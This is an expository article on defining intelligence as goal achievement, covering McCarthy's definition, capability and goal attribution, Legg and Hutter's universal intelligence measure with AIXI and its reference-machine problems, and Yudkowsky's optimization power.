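# Goal achievement in the world as a criterion for general intelligence

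## What it means to define intelligence by goal achievement

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define a person, animal, company or computer program as intelligent to the degree that it can achieve its goals, whether or not it thinks the way people do. The best-known version of this definition comes from John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and said that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

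### McCarthy's definition, phrase by phrase

McCarthy's definition judges success by an agent's goals but doesn't specify which goals are worth having. A swindler who reliably cheats people out of their savings meets the definition just as well as a doctor who reliably cures them. Both have what can be called effectiveness, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes that meet its goals, whatever they are.

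In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said that we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, and that it makes no difference whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. An ability is a lasting property that a single episode may or may not reveal.

McCarthy never explained "in the world", but his remarks on IQ suggest why he included it. IQ correlates with success in life among people, but he thought a computer's score would be only weakly related to its usefulness. For example, a child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to have other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can do this easily. A test that predicts effectiveness in one kind of agent may therefore not predict it in another, so it is safer to judge an agent by what it achieves.

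McCarthy counted only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, which excludes what muscle, money, tools and other people's help contribute. He put few limits on the kind of computation, and researchers were free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, or far more computing than people can do. Yet in the same text he complained that chess programs, which already played at grandmaster level, substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the freedom he gave researchers, since a program that wins by brute search still achieves its goal by computation. When asked whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could characterize in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

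### Luck, ability and resources

Suppose an AI agent runs a small shop, setting prices, ordering stock and paying suppliers. In its first June it orders a hundred umbrellas, the month turns out wet, and the shop makes a good profit. The agent succeeded, but it may have been lucky, since an agent that ordered goods at random would also sometimes order umbrellas in a wet month. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe an extreme case, an imaginary text generator called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every next word fragment at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any good answer that a real language model gives, yet very few claims of ability are true of it.

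The shop agent's ability is a matter of what would happen over many months, wet and dry, with other suppliers and other customers. Even a solid record over many months mixes two things. Put the same software in charge of two shops, one with £500 in the bank and the other with £500,000 and a delivery van. The second will very likely earn more, and none of the difference is intelligence in McCarthy's sense, because the computation is the same in both. To isolate the computational part one would hold the money, the van and the neighbourhood fixed and change only the decision-making. (This gets harder once an agent has earned its wealth and authority through its own earlier decisions.)

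McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) gives an example of the same split from the heating in his house. It was too hot upstairs, although neither thermostat had wrongly registered cold. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck, so the goal went unmet even though the computation was correct.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

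Attempts to make the definition exact use the same few terms. An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything it acts on or observes, which for the shop agent includes customers, suppliers, the bank and the weather. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. The shop agent's policy might include "Order no umbrellas while more than thirty remain."

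A policy also specifies what a system would do in situations that never come up. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows a system's policy, and so knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, rather than just how it behaved during one period of observation. This is why it is more natural to attribute ability to a policy than to a track record.

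A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers express how far each outcome meets a goal. Because actions rarely have certain results, theorists usually grade a policy by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the policy makes each outcome:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is the policy, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | π) is the probability of an outcome under that policy, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent and utility is profit. A large order of umbrellas earns £400 if it rains and loses £100 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 100 = 50. A small order earns £80 if it rains and £10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 31. The large order is the better policy even though it loses money seven times out of ten, so anyone who judged the agent on one order would probably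 misjudge it.

Not everyone states goals in this form. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from a reward signal), holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of the reward, a single number received from outside. McGregor and colleagues use a simpler goal, which is to maximize the probability that an event called success happens at least once. The choice affects measurement. If success need happen only once, an agent that keeps a shop solvent for fifty years looks the same as one that turns a single profit.

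### Capability as what a system would do if it tried

Failure, like success, can be misleading evidence of ability. If the shop's owner forbids sales on credit, the agent will have no record of managing credit well, but that doesn't show that it couldn't. For this reason, philosophers have long defined abilities conditionally. Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to AI models, proposing roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task were it to "try".

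They keep the quotation marks because they do not want to assume that a model has a will. In their account, a model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that thing. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same under changes that do not matter. If a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer. But it would still output 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it was repeating a number, not adding, and was right only by coincidence.

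Such coincidences occur in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 experiment on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the score came from crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and performance fell when the experimenters wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. Evaluators can just as easily miss an ability that a model has, because models often fail under one wording of a task and succeed under another, or refuse a request they could carry out. Harding and Sharadin therefore require only that trying reliably leads to success under some set of conditions, such as a particular phrasing or way of sampling the model's answers.

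The conditional definition has well-known difficulties. J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses may still have had the ability to hole it. Including the word "reliably" in the definition mostly answers this objection. Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if they chose to, but they cannot choose to, so it seems odd to say that they can take one. A model that never tries a task under any conditions raises a similar problem, because the conditional, read as a bare if-then statement, is true of it by default. Harding and Sharadin do not claim to have a complete theory of ability, but they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs, and suggest examining its internal states in such cases.

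Capability in this sense also differs slightly from effectiveness. To assess capability, an evaluator picks a task and asks whether the system would succeed at it. Effectiveness concerns the agent's own goals, so assessing it requires some way to tell whether the agent has goals and what they are.

### What it takes to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that whether a system has goals depends partly on how someone chooses to look at it. An observer can predict the system's behavior from its physical make-up, or can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what those beliefs and desires make sensible. The stance is justified when the predictions are good.

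The standard test case is the thermostat. McCarthy's 1979 example switched the heat on when the room was a degree below the set temperature and off when it was a degree above. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat and that he had chosen the example partly to provoke. But he thought the ascription was legitimate and modestly useful, because thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms and the same beliefs and goal describe them all. The philosopher John Searle found the idea absurd. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, getting the three beliefs in reply, and admiring his courage. The anecdote doesn't address McCarthy's point about usefulness.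 McCarthy also limited what he ascribed, preferring the fewest beliefs that still accounted for the behaviour, so he would ascribe none to a stone.

*The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) accepts McCarthy's definition and uses Dennett's idea to fill what Sutton saw as its one gap, a test for having a goal. Under this test, a system has a goal when an observer can predict or control it better by looking at the results it produces than by looking at its inner workings. A thermostat has a goal for the householder, who only needs to know that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, but not for the engineer repairing it. Similarly, a weak player does best to assume that a chess program's goal is checkmate, but if the program is shallow, the programmer who wrote it may predict it better from the code.

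Sutton accepted that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer. This is awkward for anyone who wants to measure intelligence, because the chess program would stop being a goal-achieving system for its author once the author understood it well enough, even if it still played the same moves. An older criterion, which Sutton also admired, handles this problem better. In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted an air bubble, which rises through water and stays trapped under an upturned jar, with a frog, which keeps trying until it finds a way around. The frog varies its means but keeps the same end, and an observer can test this by moving the jar.

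Some such restriction is necessary because goals can otherwise be attributed too easily. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system within their framework can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial, such as saying that a rock has the goal of staying still. Usually several descriptions fit the same policy equally well. Agents therefore have to be distinguished from other systems by how much a goal description helps predict their behavior. In practice, most measures of effectiveness avoid the problem by fixing the goal in advance.

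In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and denied that large language models have one. He argued that predicting the next word fragment does not qualify because it changes nothing in the world. Patel answered that a model trained to solve olympiad problems surely has the goal of solving them, and Sutton allowed that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His 2016 essay suggests a more permissive answer. An owner who leaves a language model in charge of a shop predicts its behavior by outcomes ("it will reorder milk before we run out"), and nobody, including its makers, could predict it as well by reading its billions of parameters. By the 2016 test, that agent has goals regardless of how it acquired them.

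### Thinking or acting, human or rational

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, by classifying the field's aims according to whether researchers care about how a system thinks or how it acts, and whether they compare it with people or with an ideal of rationality. This gives four aims: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. Acting rationally means doing what one can expect to best achieve one's goals.

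McCarthy's definition belongs under acting rationally. So do the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which is based on success across all environments, and measures of how improbable an agent's results are or how much of its surroundings it controls. Economic measures fall between acting rationally and acting humanly, because they assess results but often use human work as the standard. Lists of human mental faculties fall under thinking humanly. Criteria based on how efficiently a system learns fit none of the four categories very well, because they concern how a system came to act well, and a person or a machine could equally set the standard.

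The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation, is the classic example of acting humanly. McCarthy considered it one-sided. He thought a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but one that fails may still be intelligent and lack the knowledge of people needed to imitate them. His own research was closer to thinking rationally. He wanted programs to represent knowledge in mathematical logic and infer from it what to do.

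That may be why McCarthy was careful, in his private notes, not to treat success as all there is to intelligence. In *Defining intelligence* (1983) he doubted that a definition would be of much use to the field, which needed to identify separate mechanisms such as search, pattern matching and learning from experience. He still sketched one, in which an intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes about its situation and good at deciding what to do, given goals. He wrote that understanding "may be demonstrated by successful action but isn't identical with it", since it involves drawing appropriate inferences from what one believes. His 2007 sentence keeps goal achievement but no longer mentions understanding. An agent can achieve its goals without understanding if, for example, it copies every price from the shop across the road. It could do well for years without knowing why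 those prices work, but it would have no prices to copy if that shop closed.

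## Legg and Hutter's measure of success across all environments

McCarthy's definition does not specify how many kinds of situation an agent must handle to count as intelligent. A shop agent that copies the prices of the shop across the road may do well in that street and badly in most others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, theorists now at Google DeepMind, made breadth part of the definition and wrote it as an equation.

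### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, including McCarthy's. They noticed three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

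The sentence omits learning, reasoning and understanding, which many of the collected definitions mention. In *Universal Intelligence*, the paper that contains the equation, Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent without them would fail in many environments, so a broad enough measure of success indirectly measures them, along with any useful capacities that people lack. Some definitions are harder to reconcile with this view, such as the psychologist H. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity", which stresses learning over performance. Legg and Hutter account for learning by giving slow learners lower scores, since an agent gets little reward while it is still working out what to do.

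### Building the formula

In the formal version, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the goal, as in Sutton's account, is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose reward because an examiner cannot explain a task in words to a dog or to an arbitrary machine, but can reward it for doing the right thing. (Some critics object that this is a single fixed goal, though *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to many other utility functions.)

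In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, a guess of one is right half the time, and guesses of zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a guess of two is right 81 per cent of the time, and a good agent will notice this and switch to guessing two.

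The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward, which is its expected utility if utility is total reward. Total reward could grow without limit in an endless game, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments where it can never exceed 1. The coin game's prizes would have to shrink from round to round for it to qualify.

They then consider every such environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. This class includes chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe, because no known law of physics is impossible to compute in the required sense. The class is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally.

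The weight of an environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop will print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce them. The length of a program depends on the language it is in, so the definition also has to fix a reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer (technically a universal Turing machine) that runs the programs. Each environment then receives the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every additional bit. The intelligence of a policy π is the weighted sum of its successes:

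Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

μ ranges over all the environments in the class, and Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1.

### Why simple environments weigh more

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an IQ test asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct because it is the simpler continuation. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will on average score higher.

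Another of their examples shows why the words "on average" matter. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You receive the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person says yes every time. Unknown to you, the stranger will shoot you if you say yes in the thirteenth round, so only a player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern is likely to survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what you knew. A sum over all environments can reflect this, because environments without such a trap have shorter descriptions and so outweigh those with one.

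Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment could be extremely complex and still give full reward whatever the agent did. It would be trivially easy but have a tiny weight in the formula.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection has some force, because how an agent should rank explanations is a separate question from how much each task should count towards its score. Someone could prefer simple explanations and still think that running a hospital should count for more than guessing coin flips. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any weighted sum also assumes that success at such different tasks can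 be added together.

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked their formula against a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even obvious patterns. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, also scores very low because it excels in only one environment, which has a small weight, and fails in nearly all others. A crude learner that records which action has produced the highest reward after each observation scores well above Deep Blue.

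An agent that remembers two steps instead of one does better still, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. Looking ahead also helps. In a game with a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a little each turn and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting on the same turn would. An agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to climb. Legg and Hutter thought that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

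AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its probabilities. After each observation it updates them by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. Before each action it considers every possible future, averages the total reward over all the hypotheses and takes the action with the highest average. It has no separate drive to explore, because the average already includes the later rewards that an experiment's results are likely to help it earn.

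By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, adds that AIXI does not win in every environment and that a more specialized algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI's position at the top does not independently support the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he had designed to match AIXI's equations.

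### A toy case

To see the effect of the weights, suppose that only three environments exist: a puzzle about lists, a puzzle about logical rules, and a small shop. A specialist solves the list puzzle perfectly and scores zero in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three. Programming language A has built-in commands for handling lists, and language B has them for logical rules.

| Environment | K in language A | Weight | K in language B | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
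|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List puzzle | 2 | 0.2500 | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Logic puzzle | 4 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shop | 7 | 0.0078 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Υ of specialist** | | **0.250** | | **0.0625** | | |
| **Υ of generalist** | | **0.224** | | **0.224** | | |

In language A the specialist scores higher, 0.250 to 0.224, although it is useless in two of the three environments. The list puzzle carries 78 per cent of the total weight, so the generalist would need to score above 0.78 in every environment to overtake the specialist. In language B, with the same agents and environments, the specialist's score falls to 0.0625 and the generalist's stays at 0.224.

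### Dependence on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but mathematicians usually regard this as harmless because of the invariance theorem. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. The toy case obeys the theorem, with a difference of only two bits. But the complexity appears in an exponent, so two bits change a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of 100 bits, the size of about 12 characters of text, would allow a factor of about 10^30.

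Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They then define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it receives most of the weight.

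An AIXI built on that machine starts out almost convinced that any departure from the policy leads to ruin. As long as it follows the policy, everything it observes fits that belief as well as it fits normal hypotheses, so the belief never weakens. AIXI could refute the belief only by departing from the policy, which it will do only if its prospects are already so poor that it has little to lose. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For example, if the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right and earns nothing for the rest, the dogmatic AIXI will stick to the policy and be right a third of the time, while an agent that tossed a coin would be right half the time.

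An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any given AIXI also scores almost 0 on some version of the measure, even though the best possible score there is almost 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Hutter, who devised AIXI, and his co-author Leike conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

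A pure predictor with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out what it missed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

Leike and Hutter also showed that no policy is superior to any other if superiority means doing at least as well in every environment and better in some, a comparison that uses no weights. For any two policies that eventually act differently, some computable environment rewards the first forever after that point and never rewards the second, and another does the opposite. The whole ranking therefore comes from the weights.

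### What defenders of the measure reply

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly capable agents. This is plausible, since nobody would arrive at a dogmatic machine by accident. But it is hard to say what makes a machine simple. One suggestion is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but, as Leike and Hutter observe, someone then has to choose the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by ranking universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he proved that no stable ranking exists.

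A second reply is that good agents can recover from initial assumptions that suit a different machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score well on any machine if it can train on sample environments before the test. Training would help ordinary agents less, and Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for them. The samples must also come from some machine, so the test still favours whatever that machine makes common.

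They also consider choosing a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that the weight of each challenge would reflect how likely an agent is to encounter it. This seems the most promising answer for measuring how effective an agent is in our world rather than in general, and it restores McCarthy's "in the world", which Legg and Hutter had replaced with every computable world. But it gives up the claim to measure intelligence independently of setting, and it would require someone to build such a machine.

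Leike and Hutter proved that terrible machines exist, but not that rankings differ much between reasonable ones. No theorem rules out that most machines an engineer would pick give similar rankings. This is an empirical question, and there has been little work on it.

### Approximating a score that nobody can compute

Even with a fixed machine, no one can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every string. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, giving randomness as an example. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice mathematicians run many statistical tests. If they had defined randomness by those tests, someone could have built a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all.

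Legg and Veness turned the definition into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. This avoids calculating K. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it, so shorter programs are drawn more often and automatically count for more in the average.

They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added an instruction for producing random symbols. They allowed each environment 1,000 computation steps per turn and discarded any that needed more. In half of the environments they reversed the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

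They tested most agents on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. From worst to best, they were an agent that chose at random, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard trial-and-error method) in order of increasing sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not keep its advantage in shorter runs. Giving it more planning per move consistently raised its score.

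Changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs made no qualitative difference to the results, which is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less than the theorems might suggest. But these were all minor variations on one language, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point, though they found it encouraging that BF was the first machine they had tried. The test also depended on their judgement of which agents ought to win, so it could confirm only that the measure agrees with experts about a few simple learners. The environments were tiny symbol games. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, though many of those with around thirty already looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

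Two papers from 2026 argue that such difficulties are fatal. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that nobody can list every environment and task, so any test will be biased towards the ones it includes. Random sampling partly answers this, because a test can estimate performance across all environments without including each one. But Legg and Veness still chose the language they sampled from, and their time limit excluded environments that take long to compute. Chen also finds the definition too broad, since viruses that infect several species cope with varied environments, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent. That complaint applies more to the informal sentence than to the formula, because a virus would earn almost nothing in the coin game.

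Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, label the definition "Not Feasible". They argue that no system with finite resources could perform strongly on everything computable, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, though Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes all environments count equally. In making this argument, they treat Υ as a target, but it is a scale, and a scale is useful even if nothing reaches the top. Simple environments also carry so much weight that a finite agent can score quite well on Υ without mastering everything. Their other objection, that a goal for the field needs a clear way to measure progress, is fair given how little testing anyone has done.

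Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so an agent only needs a table of AIXI's moves for a long enough opening stretch. After that, so little reward is left that the agent can do anything. Nobody could fill in such a table, and it would be unimaginably large, but an agent that had one would score almost as high as AIXI.

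### Ignoring the cost of computation

The table example suggests the further objection that Υ does not account for how much computing an agent does. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

Legg and Hutter considered such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines it made possible were intelligent. They add that we would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters, but as a separate quantity,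 the amount of intelligence per unit of computation. Υ does favor efficient learning, since an agent that learns from less experience starts earning reward sooner.

The rat is a good argument against dividing an agent's score by the size of its brain, but it does not show that a definition can ignore time. In the formal framework, agent and environment strictly alternate, so the agent can take as long as it needs over each action. An agent that took a week to calculate perfect prices for a shop would have a high Υ, but it would fail to achieve its goals because the customers would have left. Legg and Hutter did suggest replacing K with measures of complexity that include running time, such as one devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. But those measures count the running time of the environment's program, to make the score computable, and not the agent's.

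AIXI is the extreme case of the same idealization. It is incomputable, so it is not among the computable environments it considers, and it cannot represent itself as a physical part of the world whose calculations use time and energy. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and cite a 2025 extension that places agents inside their environments. They also note that known brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

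### How DeepMind used the measure in 2026

Genewein and colleagues still use the Legg–Hutter score, though they say that their use "is not literal". They study the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system roughly as capable as a median human, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They use the score to place both on a continuum with AIXI at the far end, and it gives them a reason to think there is a great deal of room above human level. They do not calculate it for any system.

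When they need a threshold, they say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest focusing on tasks of present or future human interest, either by excluding other tasks, which would void many of AIXI's guarantees, or by giving them less weight. Changing the reference machine is one way to shift the weights, and they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it.

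They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, so it should be compared with the method used to train a language model, judged over the whole course of learning. To compare a trained model with AIXI, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

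## Optimization power, or reaching outcomes that are unlikely by chance

Legg and Hutter grade an agent on every computable environment. Another approach is to take one result in one setting and work out how unlikely a result at least that good would have been by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this approach in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, and called the quantity optimization power.

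### How to count the bits

The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a default probability for each of them. You find the outcome the agent reached, add up the default probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ P(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

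Suppose the shop agent has to choose which of ten new products to stock. It can stock or skip each one, so there are 1,024 possible selections. Assume that by default all of them are equally likely, as if someone tossed a coin for every product. Suppose also that only four selections, including the one the agent chose, would have earned at least as much as the agent's did. The default probability of doing this well is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the agent exerted 8 bits of optimization power.

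Each further bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Most designed objects take far more than 20 bits. A Toyota Corolla contains very roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle of any kind. Better cars are possible, but the Corolla ranks above so many other arrangements that its designers exerted an enormous number of bits of optimization power.

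Yudkowsky preferred rarity to utility because utilities have no natural unit or zero. As he explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, you can add 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them by 5, without changing what it prefers, so you can't use average utility to compare the intelligence of two agents with different goals. Rarity, measured as the chance of doing at least as well by default, means the same thing for any goal. He also wanted a definition that wasn't built around people, as he thought IQ was.

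An agent with an undemanding goal therefore can't score highly. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is for a certain coin not to land heads on its next toss. The AI can exert at most one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporizes the coin and encloses a star in solar collectors to power checks that the coin is gone.

Bits add up across independent tasks because the probabilities multiply. Another commenter found this odd. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states exerts 3 bits, and if someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, the total rises to 6, though the machine is no better at puzzles. The total therefore measures work done. Ability is closer to the number of bits expected from a single attempt, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines an action's optimization power this way, as the average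 over its possible outcomes.

### Choosing the goal afterwards

Anyone who can choose the goal after seeing the result can find optimization everywhere. Toss a coin 30 times and you get a sequence with a probability of about one in a billion. A mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what happens. Naming the sequence as the goal takes as many bits as writing it down, so it doesn't shorten the description.

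He also thought that a high score was strong evidence that some optimizer had been at work. A commenter objected that this depends on what optimizers usually achieve. The score measures only how unlikely the result is without an optimizer, and you also need to know how likely it would be with one. If any optimizer present would have exerted at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good has a default probability of only 1 in 1,024.

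### Why Yudkowsky added "efficient" and "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with optimization power. His definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* was "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Natural selection shows why Yudkowsky wanted the word "efficient". It has produced butterflies and rabbits, which represent a vast number of bits of optimization compared with a random arrangement of molecules, but it needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky expected that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs than biology has, so he called evolution stupid by human standards. A commenter on *Optimization* similarly noted that if you ignore time and the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist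 Robin Hanson objected, and Yudkowsky soon conceded that the method was very naive.

"Cross-domain" excludes narrow specialists. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, and both results are very unlikely by chance, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. People can build both, and can also take up tasks their ancestors never faced.

Only the optimization part of Yudkowsky's three-part definition has a formula. Legg and Hutter wrote breadth into their equation as a sum over environments, whereas Yudkowsky expressed it only as an adjective. He accepted that he might be able to say only that some minds are more intelligent than others, without ranking them all.

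### Ten million identical bits

A reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby tested the measure with two tasks. The first is to write ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the second task seems to take much more intelligence than the first, which a few lines of code can do.

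Toby also asked about a travelling-salesman problem, where the aim is to find a short route through many cities. If only two strings of that length encoded an acceptable route, finding one would score the same as writing ten million zeros.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the arithmetic. He replied that the first task looks easy because a person effortlessly thinks of a short program that solves it. A searcher that could only submit random strings to a tester, and learn whether they passed, would find the identical bits harder to produce than the song. A mind could also exist that barely sees the pattern in the first task but finds it very easy to sing MP3s. Toby had in mind what Yudkowsky called impressiveness, which is how hard a result is for a human to achieve. Impressiveness depends on how people search and what they find obvious, so Yudkowsky thought it should be built from the simpler notion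 of optimization and kept separate from it.

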